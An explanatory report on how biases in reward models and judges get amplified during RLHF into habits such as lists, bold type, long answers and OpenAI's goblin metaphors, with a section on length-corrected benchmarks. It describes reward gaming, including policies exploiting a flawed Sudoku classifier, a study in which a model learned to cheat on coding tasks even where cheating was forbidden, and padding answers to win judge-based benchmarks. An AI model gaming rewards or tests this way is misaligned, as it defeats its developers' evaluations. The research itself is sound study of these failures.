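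Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap back to the judges. Only pairs in which one answer has the feature and the other lacks it can create the gap. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges, the gap has the same sign as their average log-odds of choosing the answer with the feature in those pairs. This average can be negative even when judges choose that answer most of the time. If judges favour a list by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten and reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth, they pick the list 54 per cent of the time, but the average log-odds is slightly negative. Lists would then become less common under weak optimisation. A few cases where a list is plainly absurd could in principle outweigh a mild general preference for lists.

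Researchers tested the theory on sycophancy, which is a habit of content more than form. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made a chat model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, although it checks only the direction of the effect and not the size that the formula predicts.

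### Why training stops short

No real training run reaches the formula's optimum, because the formula assumes that a policy can give any probability to any answer and that optimisation continues until nothing improves. Developers often make only one or two passes over the prompts. Each change to the network's weights affects many answers at once, so training can't easily add lists to one kind of answer without affecting others. PPO's clipping also limits each update, and DPO uses only the pairs in its training data.

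The reward for a list also depends on the question, because a reward model scores the answer together with the question. It may reward a list of countries but penalise a bulleted condolence letter. In that case, the share of lists levels off well below 100 per cent.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a finding that raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ slowed training but didn't give better answers at any given distance from the starting model. A strong penalty would then work much like stopping training early, limiting how far a habit grows without making the reward less biased.

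### A few hundred biased pairs

Measuring amplification requires a reward model whose bias is known, so Zhang and colleagues built one. They took 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and removed those containing the feature they were studying (lists or bold type). They then added a small number of counterfactual pairs in which the version with the feature always won. After training a reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 new counterfactual pairs for each feature.

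| Biased pairs added | Prefers the list | Prefers bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

The smallest dose, at most about 100 pairs, produced most of the preference for lists. The preference for bold type needed a larger dose and rose sharply between doses of 0.35 and 0.70 per cent. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the small steps in the list column could be noise, but the rise from 51 to 77.5 per cent is too large to be.

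The design made the bias easy to learn. The added pairs differed only in format, and the rest of the data contained no lists that could have contradicted them. The test pairs were also of the same kind as the added ones. Ordinary preference data is messier, so a 0.7 per cent imbalance there would probably have less effect, but real imbalances are usually much larger.

The reward model trained on preference data without any bold type still chose the bold version 57.5 per cent of the time. It started from Llama 3's chat model, which already uses a lot of bold, so the preference may have come from there. Cleaning the preference data doesn't remove biases already in the starting model.

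These percentages measure how often the reward model scored one version higher, not by how much. A reward model that gave every list an extra 0.01 points would score 100 per cent on this test and have almost no effect on a policy. So the 77.5 per cent here can't be converted into a gap of 1.24 the way a share of human judges can.

### Offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO

Zhang and colleagues next trained chat models against a reward model with both biases. It scored the bold version higher in 83 per cent of test pairs and the list version higher in 80 per cent. They started from a Llama 3 8B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, because it used little formatting, and compared three methods on the same 60,000 prompts.

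For offline DPO, the starting model generated five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the chat model trained on those pairs. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three batches of 20,000, and after each batch the updated model generated the answers for the next. In PPO, the reward model scored new answers from the current policy throughout training. The table also includes two earlier public models that other projects trained from the same starting model without injected pairs.

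| Model | Answers with a list | Answers with bold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 0.4% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% |
| Earlier iterative DPO model (RLHFlow) | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| Earlier PPO model (OpenRLHF) | 57.4% | 7.9% |

Under iterative DPO, the share of answers containing bold type rose from about one in 270 to more than one in four. The RLHFlow model used bold even more, so this kind of growth doesn't require deliberately injected bias.

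The difference between offline and iterative DPO comes largely from their training pairs. A model can learn to prefer bold only from a pair in which one answer has it and the other doesn't. The starting model used bold in 0.37 per cent of answers, so if its samples were independent, only about 2 per cent of prompts would have at least one bold answer among the five. Offline DPO uses only these few examples throughout training. Once bold appears in 4.2 per cent of answers, about 19 per cent of prompts have at least one bold answer. In the second round of iterative DPO, the reward model can therefore choose a bold answer for about ten times as many prompts as in the first, which makes bold still more common in the third.

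Consistent with this, the iterative model had about as much bias after its first round, with 20,000 prompts, as the offline model had after all 60,000. Further pairs from the starting model added little bias, while pairs from the updated model added a lot. Training on the model's latest samples is normally an advantage because it corrects the mistakes the model makes now instead of the ones it made before training, but it reinforces a bias for the same reason.

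The online methods differed from offline DPO in more than their use of fresh samples. Iterative DPO also replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty in round three measured distance from the round-two model rather than the original. Under the formula, three such rounds could multiply the odds by $\exp(d/\beta)$ three times. PPO ran with a KL coefficient a tenth the size of DPO's. The experiment therefore shows that these online methods, as commonly run, amplify format bias more than offline DPO, but not how much of the difference is due to sampling alone. PPO and iterative DPO also didn't rank consistently across the two earlier models.

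The shares also show how far training fell short of the optimum. *BA-DPO* (2026) defines a policy's "tilt" toward a feature as $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds between two versions of an answer, one with the feature and one without. Offline DPO multiplied the overall odds of a list by 2.2, which is roughly equivalent to a tilt of 0.08 points at $\beta = 0.1$. With a reward gap of that size, the version with a list would be preferred only 52 per cent of the time. If the policy had reached the optimum for a gap of even 0.5, it would have used lists in about 98 per cent of its answers.

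In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3's chat model, which already used a lot of formatting. Offline DPO increased both lists and bold with all four reward models they tried, including the one trained on data with no lists or bold. Best-of-n sampling had a milder effect. With the reward model biased towards both, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Best-of-n is limited because it can only choose an answer with a list if at least one of the n answers has one. If 20 per cent of answers have lists, the best of eight can have one at most 83 per cent of the time.

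All of these runs used a reward model that stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could keep exploiting the same error. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared a fixed reward with one updated during training. Both rewards came from a classifier trained to recognise expert-written answers. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the fixed reward, but only from 553 to 648 with the updated one.

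### Length

A study of answer length made researchers take this problem seriously. Developers had noticed for years that answers got longer during RLHF, but largely attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained Llama 7B models with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD).

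During PPO, answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Researchers sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each group. A gain within a group would suggest that PPO had improved answers without making them longer. Such gains made up about 2 per cent of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, where answers were already close to the maximum length.

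The 2 per cent figure is somewhat fragile, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers to 120 tokens on average and made more of them comparable. The share unrelated to length was then 15 per cent, which is still small but well above the better-known 2 per cent.

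Their second experiment dropped the reward model altogether. They trained with PPO on a reward that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, with $L$ set at 156 for WebGPT. A simulated panel of LLM judges then compared the results with the model's answers before PPO:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
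|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight samples, no PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in all three settings. A preference for long answers among the judges doesn't seem to explain this on its own. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples (last row) averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent of the time. Training toward longer answers must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition and so pushes the model to fill the extra space with description. Without the penalty, the length-only policy won only 53 per cent of the time on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD, so some of the added length may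 have been useful.

The reward model was already strongly biased towards length before PPO started. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only 55.7 per cent of the time, yet the reward model trained on that data gave scores that correlated with length at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It predicted the human choice 61.5 per cent of the time, 11.5 points better than guessing, and always picking the longer answer would have achieved about half of that gain. So the bias grows twice, first when the reward model learns from the judges and again when the policy learns from the reward model.

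Later work qualifies these findings but does not overturn them. Most of the reward models examined in *One Bias After Another* (2026) are newer ones trained to have no length bias, yet scores from two of them still correlated with length at 0.27 and 0.37 on a standard test set. These correlations are weaker than Singhal's, but the two studies measured them differently, and some correlation is legitimate if longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) still treats it as established that a slight length skew grows during RLHF, and warns that correcting one bias can push the policy toward others. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, also treats length bias as an unsolved problem.

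Answers don't inevitably grow longer, however. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared two reward models, one of which had learned from people's written comments as well as their choices. The policy trained against that model gave shorter answers than the other policy, and LLM judges preferred its answers.

### Why form comes before substance

A reward model usually rewards both lists and good content, but a policy tends to learn lists first because they are easier for both models to learn. The reward model can detect a bullet from a single character, but it can detect a wrong cooking time only if it has learned the right one. For the policy, starting with a bullet is one change that raises the reward on thousands of prompts, while getting facts right requires a different change for almost every question.

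Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested part of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews. The model was rewarded for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, such as a rating above six out of ten, and for negative text otherwise. During training, a spurious feature, such as the word "review", appeared whenever the target did, so the model could earn full reward by following either one. The researchers then tested the model on prompts that had only one of the two.

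The study measured how easy each feature was to extract by its minimum description length, which is roughly the number of bits a simple classifier needs to identify the feature from the model's internal representations, with fewer bits meaning an easier feature. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the more likely the model was to follow the target feature.

Counterexamples, meaning training prompts in which the spurious feature appeared without the target, helped, but hard targets needed many more of them. Before the model stopped relying on the spurious feature, counterexamples had to be 1 per cent of the prompts for one fairly easy target, 5 per cent for the film rating and 50 per cent for a target based on counting spaces. If the same holds for chat models, including a few badly formatted preferred responses in the preference data won't teach a reward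 model to ignore formatting when the alternative is to check the facts.

That step is an extrapolation. Cruz and colleagues used a small, old model, and their features were in the prompt, whereas bullets are in the answer. They also discarded runs in which training failed. But Singhal and colleagues found a similar pattern in real preference data. Their reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. Where confidence was high, the models usually preferred the longer answer, including when they were wrong. A small set of easy pairs seems to have trained the models to rely on length, while the harder pairs had little effect.

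A model can learn form before substance even when the reward is correct. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined models' internal features during short training runs on mathematics problems. The features that grew along with the reward mostly responded to paragraph breaks, new lines, markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Strict accuracy, which requires the answer in the expected format, rose strongly, while lenient accuracy, which accepts other formats, rose only modestly. The format was useful here because a program had to find the answer. Longer runs may teach more mathematics, but a developer who stops early may get most of the change in form and little of the change in substance.

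Pang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can make most of a model's outputs invalid when the easy feature is also wrong. They trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids, with a reward from a classifier that judged whether a grid was valid. Of the million grids in the classifier's training data, 500 (0.05 per cent) were invalid grids labelled as valid, and all 500 ended in the digit 7. The classifier was 99.3 per cent accurate on ordinary test grids, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of the policy's grids that ended in 7 rose to about 85 per cent, and fewer than 15 per cent of its grids were valid. A model trained only to imitate the same data, including the errors, got 74.7 per cent right.

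The classifier's high accuracy on the old data was no protection, because it is a poor guide to accuracy on the answers a policy will learn to produce. Grids ending in 7 were almost absent from the test set, so an error that affected all of them barely lowered the classifier's measured accuracy.

The same team found that reinforcement learning made a Chinese-to-English translation model overuse particular words and punctuation. Experts had marked errors in a set of translations, and a reward model learned from these marks to predict which words were free of error. The experts had accepted 98.3 per cent of the ellipses, which are hard to get wrong. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, and the translations scored lower than before on a standard quality measure. In another run the model overused "conduct", as in "the 66 countries and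 regions have been able to conduct the evidence", and in a third it overused "in accordance with".

Which tic developed therefore depended partly on the training run. If chat models behave similarly, one may overuse a particular word only because that word happened to score slightly higher and training multiplied its odds. However, these translators were small, specialised models, and a modern chat model is much better at using "conduct" where it fits.

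Optimisation can also make outputs shorter. Pang and colleagues also trained a summariser to agree with its source articles, using a reward model whose training data contained no summary shorter than seven tokens. More than 90 per cent of the resulting summaries were one or two tokens long, or empty. Chat models often pad their answers because their reward models have tended to favour length, and a different error in the reward would have produced a different habit.

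### A format that no judge preferred

A habit can also start when the preference data doesn't favor it. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores, so adding any constant $C(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss.

This would be harmless if the constant depended only on the prompt. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that it usually depends on the format of the answer too. A reward model processes the prompt and answer as one text. If all the training answers to requests for a technical article are technical articles, the model can't learn from them whether a high constant belongs to the request or to the format. The constant may then depend on both, as $C(x, \bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ stands for the typical form of the answers. The paper calls this prompt-template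 bias.

The error doesn't show up when the reward model is trained, because both answers in each pair have the same format and the constant cancels. It matters once the policy starts trying other formats. Suppose a user asks for an advertisement and the policy writes a technical article on the right subject. The article may receive the high constant that the reward model learned from other prompts, and so score higher than a proper advertisement. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy answer such requests with articles more often, although no judge ever chose an article over an advertisement.

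To look for the effect, Wang and colleagues built a set of 50,000 prompt-response pairs in 20 formats and trained a reward model from Llama 2 7B. The model gave technical articles much higher scores on average than other formats. They then used it to rank five texts for a prompt that requested an advertising phrase about healthy eating. The technical article came first with −3.01, just ahead of the advertisement with −3.15. At $\beta = 0.1$, even this small gap of 0.14 would multiply the odds of an article over an advertisement by about four.

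The evidence covers a narrower case than the argument does. The team constructed the data so that each prompt had answers in only one format, which should make the bias worst. The article format also didn't always win, and it came last of the five when the prompt asked for a journal entry about the night sky. More varied answers to each prompt should weaken the effect, because the reward model could then learn which format the prompt called for.

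The mechanism could still matter for some of the strangest habits, such as hashtags in answers about history. If a reward model learned a high constant from requests for social media posts, where every answer had hashtags, it might reward hashtags elsewhere. Wang and colleagues didn't test this. A developer could test it by adding hashtags to ordinary answers and checking whether the reward rises, even if the preference data has no pair in which hashtags made the difference.

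## Why did OpenAI's models start mentioning goblins?

OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, in the best-documented case of a tic traced to a reward. According to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*, ChatGPT called a flaw in one product manager's code a "classic little goblin", and he counted more than 20 unprompted goblins. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI explained that a reward meant for one optional personality had favoured creature words, and that the habit had then appeared in answers the reward never scored.

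### Tracing the habit to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI wasn't alarmed at the time. It gives no absolute rates, but a word could rise by 175 per cent and still be rare, for example by going from one answer in 100,000 to nearly three.

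Mentions of goblins rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

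OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 for each personality:

| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 |

Because mentions of goblins also seemed to be increasing from one model release to the next, OpenAI suspected that something in its personality training was amplifying the habit. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither word. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks might both prompt mentions of goblins and earn high scores. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with either word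 higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

That could explain the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of all mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore tracked the two words during training, in samples with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both groups, although the reward applied only to samples with the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without the prompt.

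### The loop through fine-tuning data

All the personalities share one set of weights, so an update that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt can also make it more likely after others. OpenAI describes a second route as well, through the training data:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
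4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the word even more readily.

In the fourth step, the next model learns to imitate the reward's side effect directly. If the reused answers appear in the new data without the Nerdy prompt, the model could also learn to mention goblins without that prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether the new data included the prompt. It searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

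OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But withdrawing a system prompt doesn't change what a model has learned, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins from later training and filtered out examples with creature words. It was too late to do either for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, where its employees had noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Willison (2026) quoted it on his blog the day before OpenAI published its explanation. The ban appears twice in the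 base instructions, which run to more than 3,500 words, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026). Gizmodo shows it next to a rule against another tic, platitudes of the form "I will do X, not Y".

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the lines that ban goblins. Anyone could have used it to run the same requests with and without the ban and count the mentions of creatures, but OpenAI's post does not include such a count.

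### Which steps show a cause?

The concentration of goblin mentions in the Nerdy personality is only a correlation. People who choose that personality may ask more questions about fantasy games, for instance. OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities, but slang from playful parts of the web would also appear mostly where a prompt asks for playful language.

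The retirement is better evidence, because OpenAI changed something and the mentions fell. It shows that the Nerdy prompt was making an already trained model mention goblins, but not how the model learned to do so.

The comparison of rewards comes closer to identifying the cause, but answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Scoring pairs of answers that differ only in the goblins would show whether the word itself earned points, but OpenAI hasn't published such a test. If general playfulness earned the points, another word could replace "goblin" after it is removed from the data.

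The 76.2 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without the number of datasets, since it could mean 16 out of 21 or 80 out of 105. If there were 21 datasets and mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, a result at least this favourable to creatures would still occur about once in 75 tries, and OpenAI picked this reward from an unstated number of rewards. The figure also doesn't show the size of the score gap, which largely determines how fast a habit grows. Still, if the gap was real, reinforcement learning should produce more mentions of goblins under the Nerdy prompt, whatever the reason for the higher scores.

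The evidence for transfer is the parallel rise, which is again only a correlation. A second reward or a new batch of fine-tuning examples could have caused both increases. A direct test would train two copies of a model that differ only in the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's remedies come close to such a test, but it removed the reward and filtered the data together, and its post gives no goblin counts for any model trained afterwards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit to other modes, while OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

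The figures for released models also seem inconsistent with a nearly equal rise in training samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions grew about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality and by less than two thirds under the default one. Both results could be correct, since one compares samples within training and the other compares two releases with different users and questions. The samples without the Nerdy prompt may also have included other playful personalities. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The increase under the default personality is the relevant one for an ordinary user.

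The loop has the least support. GPT-5.5's data contained many examples with creature words, which is consistent with the loop, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were, what share a model had written, or how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them.

### Why creatures?

OpenAI identifies the reward but doesn't explain why it favoured goblins, and some readers of the post objected to this omission. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the scores came from a reward model or from an LLM judge with written criteria. Given the wording of the Nerdy prompt, a reasonable guess is that a judge was scoring for playful language, and creature metaphors were an easy sign of it to detect.

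Another possibility is that the judge had the habit already. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's hidden trait passed to the model in training through the scores alone. To test this, the researchers had two judges score every answer and split the reward in two:

$$r = c + \alpha s$$

Here $c$ is the average of the two scores and $s is half the difference between them. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the original reward. With $\alpha$ at 0, the model still learned the required format but no longer picked up the trait, even though $s$ accounted for only a few per cent of the reward's variance. If OpenAI's scores came from one of its own models, and that model already favoured goblins, something similar could have happened, but nobody outside the company can check this.

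The habit seems to predate GPT-5.1. OpenAI concedes that it may have started earlier, and links that remark to a Reddit thread about what ChatGPT calls people. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a search of the blogger's own chats, in which "gremlin" first appears on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025, probably with the same model. Both dates are about a year or more before the reward analysis, and "gremlin" was frequent in March and April 2025.

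Ace Linguist associates the words with Tumblr, where people call themselves "art goblins", and notes reports that OpenAI made deals in 2024 to train on data from Tumblr and Reddit. The blogger couldn't establish whether that data arrived in time to have an effect. One person's chat history is weak evidence and can't show how often ChatGPT as a whole used the words. But it is consistent with amplification, in which a reward can only strengthen a habit that the model already has. On this reading, the goblins came from web text or earlier training, and the Nerdy reward made them common.

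### Testing the spread with trained goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately recreated the habit. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and an instruction to always include a goblin, then had it answer varied requests. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on these answers, each with a different system prompt, and measured how often each copy mentioned goblins under the other prompts.

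How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When the prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the Llama model mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others. When it was the nerdy sentence, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than elsewhere, so the habit was almost entirely confined to it. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona that influences answers under every prompt, and which training changes mainly when the training prompt resembles the default. Across four behaviours, the distance between a prompt's internal representation and the default's correlated with how narrowly the behaviour was confined to that prompt (0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

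Taken alone, the nerdy result counts against OpenAI's explanation. A second experiment makes the explanation more plausible. The researchers first trained the goblin habit with no system prompt at all, then trained it again under one of three other prompts:

| Training | Goblins under the later training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
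| Later prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second stage alone had almost no effect under other prompts, but after the first stage it raised the rate under those prompts by more than 20 points. Once a habit is part of the default persona, rewarding it under one prompt can strengthen it under other prompts too. The Nerdy training may have had this effect if ChatGPT was already using "gremlin" and "goblin" in ordinary chats by early 2025.

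The amounts of exposure are very different, however. These models learned from examples that all contained a goblin, and they were already using the word in nearly half their answers before the second stage. ChatGPT's default rate must have been far lower, and its habit came partly from reinforcement learning. The paper's only reinforcement learning experiment concerned cheating on coding tasks. It rewarded cheating only under a prompt for an expert programmer, but the final cheating rate was 49.8 per cent under that prompt and 53.6 per cent under one that expressly forbade cheating.

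Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to keep goblin mentions from spreading to other prompts. While training under one prompt, they added a KL penalty for any change in the model's answers under the default prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5 per cent in Qwen and from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent in Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. A developer who wants a playful personality could therefore try to confine it to one prompt during training, rather than filter creatures out of the data after it has spread.

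Similarity between personas may also explain the order of the personalities in GPT-5.4, with Nerdy first, then Quirky and Friendly, and the businesslike ones last. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related pattern: assistants absorb more traits from fictional characters that resemble them. But playful prompts make any model more likely to use playful words, so the order alone doesn't establish that traits transferred between personas.

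### Comparable cases and less visible traits

A rewarded style can spread into places where it does measurable harm. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write small software tools. Early in training, code with several helper functions tended to earn a higher reward. By the sixth step, the model was writing elaborate helpers, but the tool's declared function name no longer matched any function in the code. The researchers could detect this only by separately counting mismatched names, because the reward barely reflected the problem.

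Riedl, whom Northeastern University (2026) quotes on the goblins, expects companies to keep missing such behaviours as they release models faster. The article compares the goblins to the 2025 fixation of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, on baseless claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Both models kept bringing up a subject unprompted, but the article gives no evidence that a reward caused Grok's fixation.

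Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. Bogdanovici asks whether compliments and the mentor's tone increased along with them, since the same reward favoured the whole Nerdy style. OpenAI's post has no figures on either. It also never returns to the complaint about an overfamiliar tone that began the inquiry, so users don't know whether that tone came from the same reward or whether removing the reward reduced it.

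## Do benchmarks reward these habits, and can scores be corrected for style?

When a benchmark ranks models by preference, the ranking depends on the judge's tastes. AlpacaEval, for example, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. If the judge prefers long answers, a developer can raise the score by making the model's answers longer, without making the model more capable.

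Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, raised models' win rates by adding one line to the prompt: "Answer with as much detail as possible." GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 per cent. When they asked for concise answers instead, it fell to 22.9 per cent. The request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7 to 24.4 per cent, above one of the leaderboard's entries for GPT-4 (23.6 per cent).

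A developer who trains a model against a similar judge can get the same gain without the prompt, and every user then gets longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the top models on AlpacaEval all used bold type, lists and exclamation marks heavily. This doesn't prove that the formatting raised their rankings, but it gives other developers little reason to train models to write plainly.

### The repeated list

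Some of the extra detail in those answers may have been useful. An earlier test by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, avoided this problem by adding length without information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

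Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3 per cent of the answers (21 of 23), and GPT-4 on 8.7 per cent (2 of 23). All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 could recognise exact repetition but usually not a paraphrase. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be from about 1 to 28 per cent. The test is also crude, since padded answers seldom repeat everything.

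Newer judges don't all prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded answers with filler and found that three judges (Llama and two models it calls Pro and Flash) preferred the longer version, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12). When the shorter answer was a truncated copy, all five chose the complete one at least 88 per cent of the time. A benchmark's length bias therefore depends on which judge it uses, and a correction made for one judge may not suit another.

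### AlpacaEval with the length term set to zero

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by asking what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past choices. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, it predicts

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

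The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the overall difference in strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the length difference on a common scale, and the tanh function levels off, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. The last part allows for instructions that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline.

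The corrected win rate leaves out the length term and averages the remaining prediction over all instructions:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a strength term of −0.5, and $\phi$ is 1. Its answer to an instruction of average difficulty is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the judge prefers the answer with probability sigmoid(0.26), or 56 per cent. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, the probability would be 22 per cent. In both cases, the corrected figure is sigmoid(−0.5), or 38 per cent.

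The correction makes the score harder to raise with a prompt, but its success varies by model. Each cell below gives the win rate before and after the correction:

| Model | Concise prompt | Standard prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
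| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

After the correction, Mixtral's score hardly changes between the concise and detailed prompts, but the older GPT-4 still gains 12.2 points, compared with 13.8 before. The paper's summary figure, a normalised spread that falls from 25 to 10 per cent, does not show this difference. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, because a model told to be concise may leave out something the user needs.

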